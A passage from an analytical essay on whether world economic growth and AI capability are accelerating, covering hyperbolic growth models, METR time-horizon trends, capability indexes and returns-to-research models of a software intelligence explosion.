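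Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly rose around the time of the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thought a one-off transition fitted the evidence at least as well. When he fitted a curve to population data up to 1700, the exponent that corresponds to Roodman's B was between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that excludes Kremer's value of 1. Roodman objected, in a comment on Garfinkel's review, that the important question is whether the exponent is above zero, because any positive value leads to a singularity if the trend continues. He is right, but the range includes zero as well as positive values, so the early data do not settle the question.

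The argument for separate revolutions therefore rests mostly on the differences between foraging, farming and industrial economies. Foragers who moved from place to place could not accumulate much property, whereas farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep draught animals. Industrial economies added fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Garfinkel cites the historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, which made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. If growth rose because circumstances like these happened to coincide, it has no built-in tendency to rise again.

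Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who had defended faster-than-exponential growth against Felten, replied to Garfinkel. He accepted that the population figure for AD 1 was probably too uncertain to show anything about acceleration. But he pointed out that a model with three separate growth rates has many more adjustable numbers than a single curve, and fits badly because growth rose gradually after 1500. He also thought that many causes, each changing at its own pace, would tend to produce smooth acceleration. Garfinkel answered that a transition could last several centuries. He added that potatoes and maize from the Americas had boosted population elsewhere during the same period, which makes the shape of the curve hard to interpret.

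Neither of them has enough data to settle this argument. Roodman, who built the continuous model, wrote that growth may well accelerate in episodes, all of which may be behind us. Holden Karnofsky had relied on the accelerating pattern to argue that this could be the most important century. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit for that pattern. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), DeLong agrees with the statistician Cosma Shalizi that the singularity already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and that we may never see such a profound change happen so quickly again.

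### Why growth stopped accelerating

World output grew by 5 per cent a year in the 1960s, according to Roodman's figures, and no decade since has matched that. Growth was 3.8 per cent in the 1970s, 3.1 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s, and between 3.5 and 4 per cent in the next two decades. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* treats the long record as evidence that radically faster growth may be possible, but says that growth over the last half-century has fallen very far behind the trend. In the United States, long one of the most technologically advanced countries, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with very little change in pace.

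Some recent research suggests that even steady percentage growth is too optimistic an assumption. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital and a rough measure of technology, rises by roughly constant amounts. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and finds that professional forecasts follow it too. In percentage terms, this is deceleration. Yet in Philippon's model of the distant past, the yearly gain also jumps to a higher level around 1650, 1830 and 1930. His results are evidence against a smooth hyperbola, but they don't rule out another jump.

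Roodman argued that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In standard models where output feeds back into population, capital and technology, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate unless the modeller assumes it. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, accepts that existing explanations need an implausibly exact balance and proposes a different explanation. In his theory, a constant number of new goods appears each year, and measured output grows steadily because of how their prices and quantities change afterwards. If he is right, steady growth is easier to explain than Roodman thought, and a return to acceleration is less natural than it seems.

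People who expect faster growth usually say that Kremer's loop broke when higher output stopped producing more people. Average births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, describes the models he finds most plausible. In these models, new ideas get harder to find, so it takes a growing number of people just to keep technology improving at a constant rate. The models can explain why growth hasn't accelerated since 1880, but they produce faster-than-exponential growth if higher output also leads to more people.

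AI could restore the loop by doing the work of the missing people. Davidson developed this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2021). Suppose that AI systems can do research and most other work. A company that doubles its income can then buy twice as many computers to run them, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Twice as many machines and AI workers produce about twice as much, which would be enough for exponential growth. If the AI researchers among them also improve technology, output more than doubles, and the next doubling comes sooner. Open Philanthropy was interested in AI powerful enough to make world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, which would double it about every three years.

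In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu judged explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was not yet justified. They considered objections including regulation and production bottlenecks. Natural resources could also interrupt the feedback loop. When Roodman added a slowly renewing resource that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy accelerated, exhausted the resource and collapsed to nothing. He hoped this was unrealistic, since people would respond to shortages, but in his model a feedback loop strong enough to cause an explosion can also end in a crash. We cannot learn from economic history whether AI research yields enough to drive the loop, because no earlier economy had AI researchers.

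The broken loop is a good explanation for why a century of steady growth does not rule out an explosion. But it is also a reason not to rely on Roodman's date. If the old loop broke and AI would start a new one, the timing depends on AI, and a curve fitted to the past output of human workers cannot predict it.

### Possibility and date

The long record is most useful as evidence against the belief that the growth rate cannot change much. A forecaster in 1500 who knew the figures in the table and extended the growth rate of the previous fifteen centuries would have predicted output of about $420 billion in 2019. Actual output was more than 170 times as large. Growth has risen enormously at least once, for reasons that few people foresaw, so a forecast of 3 per cent growth for the rest of this century needs a better justification than that 3 per cent is normal.

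The projected date depends heavily on which data the model is fitted to. When Roodman used figures that stop in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding figures up to 2019 moved it to 2047, 16 years later. Fitting a hyperbola to exponential growth produces the same pattern, with the date moving later by nearly a year for every year that passes. Starting in 1 million BC and using yearly figures after 1950 gives 2060, and fitting population instead of output gives 2175. Errors in the ancient figures make little difference to the date. When Roodman raised or lowered all the old estimates together, changing the oldest most, it stayed between 2043 and 2050. Those errors affect how far back the acceleration goes, while the date depends mainly on the last few decades, when growth was not accelerating.

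World output would also be slow to show a growth explosion that had already begun. Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two and noted that, by the time it makes up a tenth of the total, it adds 5 percentage points or more to yearly growth. But a sector that starts at 0.1 per cent of the world economy and doubles every year adds only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points in its first three years, which is well within ordinary variation from year to year. Four years later it makes up more than a tenth of the economy and has added over 6 points in the past year.

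## Testing whether AI capability is accelerating

If AI is going to cause an explosion in world output, AI systems have to improve first, so a watcher can look for acceleration in AI capability before it shows in GDP. An intelligence explosion should shorten the time capability takes to double, so the watcher needs to measure whether that doubling time is falling. High capability does not by itself show acceleration, because AI could prove theorems that mathematicians could not without getting better from one year to the next. Fast improvement does not show it either if the doubling time stays constant.

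### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known series, which tracks the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A computer can score every task.

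Professionals with about five years' experience then tried most of the tasks while being timed. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Each model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

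> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ h)^b)

Here L is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When L equals h, the chance is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizon. Setting b to 0.86 makes the factor five, and a model with a two-hour horizon then has these chances:

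| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so that a steady doubling time gives a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

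A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours; the model usually works much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who were new to the work. When METR tried the method on some of its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, a 20-hour task would take an insider between one and four hours.

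### From seven months to 3.6

On 20 November 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of AI models was now doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour. Doubling every seven months would give 2.9 doublings in the twenty months to November 2026, for a horizon of about 7 hours. Doubling every 166 days, the fastest pace within the old margin of error, would give only about 13 hours. Reaching 27 hours in that time takes nearly 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

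However, an estimate from two endpoints depends heavily on where it starts. If the calculation starts only a month later, from o3's 110 minutes, the old pace leads to about 12 hours, and reaching 27 hours takes one doubling every 4.9 months. This doubling time and the earlier one are both longer than METR's 3.6 months. Either growth was fastest towards the end of the period, or the horizons from 2025 and 2026 are not quite on the same scale.

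METR's estimates over time show the same difficulty:

| Published | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 170 | 207 days |
| 2025 | 2024 only | 170 | 143 days |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 228 | 131 days |
| November 2026 | public models | new, longer tasks added | about 110 days |

The numbers fall steadily, but the set of tasks changes twice over the same period. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new set, progress since 2023 looked about a fifth faster than before. New tasks can change the measured trend because the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. If the long tasks that METR added are easier for AI than their length suggests, the newest models' results improve the most, and the trend steepens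 even though the models haven't changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, estimates human time and difficulty for AI separately for each of the 228 tasks.

METR had good reason to replace the old tasks. It had warned that they gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, because the best models were running out of tasks they could fail. Errors in the human timings also matter most at these long horizons, and METR (2026) explained in a March note that they tend to inflate the horizons of the most capable models. One method suggested that correcting for this would cut those horizons by about 30 per cent, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. If the newer tasks have the same problem, a 30 per cent cut would reduce 27 hours to 19.

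The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a forum user, reanalysed the data to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons are really growing faster than the chart shows.

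The pace has very probably risen since 2019. The doubling time has nearly halved, while a new task set moved the estimate by only about a fifth and the timings by less than a tenth. The 143-day figure is especially useful because it comes from the original tasks. It suggests that much of the speed-up had already happened by 2024. To find out how much has happened since, METR could run a few models from 2024 and 2025 on the newest tasks and refit the whole line.

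### A faster exponential or a hyperbola

A drop from 207 days to 110 could be a single trend break, after which growth is exponential again at the new pace. Hyperbolic growth requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. METR compared the curves for models up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison ends before most of the faster growth. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the November report found the exponential trend unbroken. (The working week in the title is generous, since 27 hours is about three and a half days.)

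It will take a while to tell the difference. Suppose that from now on each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Starting at 3.6 months, all the remaining doublings fit into 36 months, and the curve reaches infinity in November 2029. Here is how it compares with steady doubling every 3.6 months:

| Date | Steady doubling | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
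| November 2027 | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| November 2028 | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |

After a year the curves differ by a factor of 1.4. ErnestScribbler found that an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people moves horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in only the newly added tasks would completely hide the difference between the curves. After two years the gap is very large, but a 37,000-hour task would take a person about nineteen working years, and nobody is going to time people on tasks that long. The practical test is to compare doubling times from one year to the next on the same tasks, while such tasks still exist.

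### Combined indexes

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into its Capabilities Index, which makes the results less dependent on one set of tasks. A statistical model assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each test, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. The index can compare two AI models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. If progress is steady, index scores plotted over time form a straight line.

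Epoch AI looked for a trend break by fitting one straight line to the best scores over time, and then two lines joined at whatever date fitted best. In December 2025 it reported a break in April 2024, with the pace rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. The bent line has extra parameters, and being free to choose the date makes it especially easy to find a bend by chance. A good check is to simulate many series with a steady trend and the same amount of noise, find the best bend in each, and see how often it is as sharp as the one Epoch AI reported.

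Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has its own version of the index, called AECI. METR studied it with access to internal data and found that progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) recounts METR's broader estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period begins at about the time of Epoch AI's break. If both findings are right, the rate has risen twice, which is better evidence of continuing acceleration than a single break would be. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quickly used METR's estimate to make a forecast for 2027,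 but how much of the increase AI itself caused is a separate question.

Mowshowitz, who believes AI progress is accelerating, allows that someone looking only at released models could see a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change of pace. A one-off jump can easily be mistaken for a faster rate. If an index normally gains 15 points a year and also jumps 7 points once, it gains 22 points that year, almost 1.5 times the usual pace, even though progress before and after the jump was the same. Mowshowitz argues that unreleased models rule this reading out because they continue the faster climb. That is a fair point if the earlier period also includes unreleased models. If it doesn't, adding them to the recent period is enough to raise the latest scores, since a company's internal models are months ahead of its public ones. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic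 had METR remove some of the key evidence from the published report.

By contrast, Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. This evidence is useful because it comes from a leading laboratory that is well placed to notice a change. But a single score above the trend could also be the start of faster growth, and only later models can show whether it was. Google's and Anthropic's findings could both be true if the two companies have progressed differently, or the two indexes may differ in where on their scales a given improvement adds the most points. Scoring both companies' models on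 both indexes would help show which explanation is right.

### Where the measures go wrong

A test becomes less informative as scores approach 100 per cent. If a long task consists of many small steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets 97 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing 23 steps in a row, and at 98.5 per cent it has an even chance of completing 46. Progress seems to have stalled on a test of single steps, where the model gained only 1.5 points, even though its result on a measure like the time horizon has doubled.

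Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI capability has no good y-axis. On a thermometer, one more degree always means the same amount hotter, but no scale of AI capability has a unit like that. A watcher who accepts this has to give up the claim that capability in general is accelerating. They can still make a claim about the length of software tasks, as long as they don't treat it as a claim about intelligence.

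Leaked questions can make progress appear to accelerate, because they have had more time to enter the training data of newer models. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular test built from real software problems, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, half of what their own tasks gave for models from 2024. They suspected that the test's time estimates were too low for the easier problems. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test was no longer useful because models had been trained on some of the problems and because many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct answers. METR keeps about 85 per cent of its own tasks private. When it left out the public ones, most models' horizons hardly changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent. METR traced the drop to the model's high scores on one group of public tasks and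 thought those scores were probably legitimate.

Spending is harder to separate from progress. A company can raise a model's score by using more computing power to train it or by letting it reason longer on each question. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Under that condition, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and the doubling time since 2019 was about a year. A lot of the much faster growth in METR's main series therefore comes from models that write out their reasoning and work through a task in many steps. Those gains are real for users, but if they come from a budget that grows several-fold every year, they will slow when the budget's growth slows. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) suspect that the more interesting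 question is whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and doubt that benchmark curves can settle it. Ordinary curves can't, but a curve of the best result for a fixed sum, say $100 of computing in total for training and use, would at least show what happens when spending stays constant.

Most tests also measure a model's best performance and reveal little about its worst. In *Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. The researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general. It still shows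 that a model's worst performance can be well below its best. The two may also improve at different speeds, but finding out would require repeating the exam with new models for several years.

Automatic scoring leaves out work that needs judgement. METR's November update included some of this work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on it. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

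*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on the capability index. Even if the ratios are right, a constant gap would not affect whether progress is accelerating, because a horizon that is always one thirty-third as long doubles just as often. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. Four months at one company is a short record, but a few more years of such data would be more useful than another benchmark.

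### What famous proofs show

On 20 November 2026, the day of METR's update, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Understanding AI reported that Alpöge had found it with Claude. A computer has checked every step. The proof is very strong evidence of the level of AI capability. Leaked answers can't explain it, because no earlier proof existed, and it gives anyone who thinks AI only recombines what people already know reason to reconsider. Because Alpöge guided the approach, it shows what a mathematician and an AI can do together, but not yet what the AI would have done alone.

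A single solved problem is very weak evidence about acceleration, because one event has no rate. The number of problems solved each year can also mislead. Suppose that 10 open problems have difficulty 1, 100 have difficulty 2 and 500 have difficulty 3, and that AI climbs one level a year. It then solves 10 problems in the first year, 100 in the second and 500 in the third. This looks explosive, although its ability has risen by the same amount each year. The same effect appears in a model that Sandberg took from Yudkowsky, where steadily improving machines astonish everyone as they pass through the human range. Conversely, once AI has solved the easier problems, the yearly number may fall even while the systems improve faster than ever.

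OpenAI's results from October 2026 are more useful in one respect, because they can be compared with the number of problems attempted, whereas most announcements of AI discoveries leave out the failures. The company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it produced solutions or progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. This figure covers only one model at one time. If OpenAI had also run its 2025 models on the same problems at the same cost, we could calculate a rate of improvement.

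Running future models on the same list would work less well, because the solutions are now public and will end up in training data. A better design is to collect 4,000 fresh problems, divide them at random into ten batches of 400 so that each has about the same mix of difficulty, and give the newest model one unused batch every six months, always with the same budget. A model with a 9 per cent success rate would solve about 36 problems in a batch, give or take 6 by chance, so a rise to 72 would be clear and a rise to 40 would not. The organisers would need at least three batches to see whether the rate of improvement had changed. Even then, they would be measuring only the number of problems solved. To learn whether the underlying ability was accelerating, they would also need to know how hard each problem was, for instance from how long it takes a mathematician, and they can only guess this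 for a problem that no mathematician has solved.

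## Testing whether AI progress feeds on itself

Forecasters need to understand the cause of a trend before they can confidently extend the trend, as the failure of von Foerster's population forecast showed. The proposed cause of an intelligence explosion is Good's loop, and researchers have begun to measure some of its parts.

### Good's argument in premises

Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine existed there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His conclusion needs five premises:

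1. People will build a machine that is better at AI research than any person.
2. That machine will design better machines than people could.
3. Each improvement speeds up research by more than the next improvement is harder to find.
4. Nothing else that research needs, such as computing power, data or time, holds it back.
5. The loop runs for enough rounds to leave human intelligence far behind.

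Good argued only for the first two. Without the other three, an explosion is far from unquestionable.

The philosopher David Chalmers defended something close to the third premise in 2010. He claimed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when all the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that later rounds would go as well. Thorstad is right, and examples of genius will not settle the matter either way, because the premise compares two quantities.

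### The returns model

Economists make the comparison with a short equation. Let A be the level of AI software, measured for instance by how much a fixed amount of computing can achieve, and let R be research effort. Then

> growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

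While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI instead does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

The table shows two cases and the borderline between them. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, so the first doubling in the table takes six months.

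| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Time to improve a thousandfold | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Time to improve a millionfold | 5.6 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| Time to become infinite | 7.5 years | never | never |

With λ at 0.6, all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first. Software cannot become infinitely good, so r would have to fall below 1 before the seven and a half years ended. The two outer cases differ by only 0.2 in λ, far too small a difference to measure today, and they look fairly similar for the first few years.

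Whether r exceeds 1 determines whether progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over the research, but not how fast progress is at that moment. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) divided the amount of text that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount a model generates to do a researcher's day of work. Assuming that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, they estimated that the chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

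If R therefore jumps a thousandfold overnight, then in the pessimistic case, with λ at 0.4, progress becomes about 16 times as fast. The first thousandfold improvement takes about five months instead of seven years, even though each doubling is slower than the one before. So a loop that slows down could still change a great deal first. The most doubtful part of this calculation is the assumption that a thousand times as many researchers could find useful things to do without more chips.

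### Harder ideas and the value of r

If A grows at a steady rate, extra research effort must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In that case r equals the number of times A has doubled divided by the number of times R has doubled, so researchers can estimate r from historical data.

Thorstad's main objection is that research productivity, the amount of progress a given effort produces, has fallen in almost every field where anyone has measured it. US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies increased their research effort about eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds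 that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so machines would face it too.

All of this is correct, but it does not show that r is below 1. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5, even though chips are often cited as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find. Chip progress did not explode, because better chips automated only a little of the research on the next ones, and companies had to keep hiring people. The r that matters for an intelligence explosion is the one for AI software.

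In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated it for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold, while the range for one of the other two fields runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

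Papers are a crude measure. Language models rely on a technique for training deep networks that came from computer vision, and a count of papers about language misses the work behind it. So Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI since late 2022. Over that period its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software tripled each year. Computing takes about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. Their figures imply very different values of r, depending on what counts as research effort:

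| What counts as research effort | r |
|---|---|
| Published papers, in three fields | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 |
| Any of these, if AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The last row uses a standard assumption that each input contributes in proportion to its share of spending. If researchers supply only a third of research effort, multiplying them has a third as much effect, and every estimate drops below 1. Eth and Davidson concluded that r was probably above 1, but they measured effort by the number of human researchers. Most of the disagreement is therefore about computing power rather than how fast ideas get harder to find.

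Agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies reuse the same few data series on software efficiency, and Davidson and Whitfill each co-wrote several of them. Those series cover years when computing power grew very quickly. Some advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help a lot in large training runs but only a little in small ones. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r may credit software with gains that depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high. They also give reasons the estimates could be too low, such as that most leave out improvements made to a model after its main training.

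Using averages from Ho and Whitfill's estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), they calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, and each later one 76 per cent as long as the one before. This result depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, although most economists assume that large teams duplicate work. If both numbers were half as large, r would be the same but the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months.

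In the same calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months, which is shorter than some single training runs now take. Software then becomes infinitely good less than two months after progress reaches ten times its present pace. Chan and colleagues say that the model breaks down at such extremes. The model is much better for showing which quantities matter than for predicting dates.

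### Whether computing power holds research back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily extra thinking can replace chips. If it is above 1, the replacement is easy, and if it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits research. The table shows what happens to research effort if the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while computing power stays the same, with both inputs weighted equally.

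| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort rises | Highest possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not at all | none |
| 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330-fold | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and employees from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If the companies responded by using much more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

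But larger models may also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of near-full-scale experiments a company could run, they estimated an elasticity of about zero. In that case, extra researchers add nothing without extra chips. A software explosion would then happen only if improvements got easier to find as software advanced, so that even a fixed team of human researchers would set one off. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

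Neither estimate deserves much weight. They come from 27 data points, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company spent on training. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, which is 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when the price of computing is calculated another way.

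A limit on progress can still be high, though. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a common economic formula with an elasticity of 0.83 and finds that an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about twelve days. People who say that chips will prevent an explosion therefore need to show that the elasticity is close to zero, not just below 1.

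Better statistics on past spending are unlikely to settle this, because companies increased staff and chips together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing how often a method that works in a small training run also works in a large one. If small runs reliably predict the results of large ones, a clever researcher needs few chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

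### Slow tasks and wider loops

Computing power is one of several possible bottlenecks. Thorstad illustrates how a bottleneck limits overall speed with an algorithm whose parts run one after another. If the parts that take nine tenths of the running time become instant and the rest cannot speed up, the whole algorithm is only ten times as fast. Research is limited in the same way if some tasks still need a person.

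But the ceiling rises as AI learns the remaining tasks. If 10 per cent of the work still needs people this year, 5 per cent next year and 2.5 per cent the year after, the greatest possible speed-up goes from 10-fold to 20-fold to 40-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model of the loop by separating gains in efficiency, which get more research out of each chip, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. When every task is necessary, a company cannot make up for a missing ability by running more copies of an AI that lacks it. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill say that infinite copies of the early model GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. No one has good data on how fast the human share is shrinking, or on which tasks AI will learn last.

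Some work also has to happen in order. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell objects that in standard models, any number of researchers can divide up the work, so doubling their number always speeds up progress by the same proportion. He finds this implausible for the enormous numbers that automation would bring, though he still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually. Training runs cause a similar delay, since some last three months or more. Companies can partly avoid it by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training shortens the runs.

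Physical limits will eventually end any feedback loop, but the room left for improvement varies greatly. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double in speed on that chip. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds in which close to half had hardly improved in several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in under a year on average. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of its own design than with others, which would produce "growth spurts". Such a spurt could look like the start of an explosion for a year or two.

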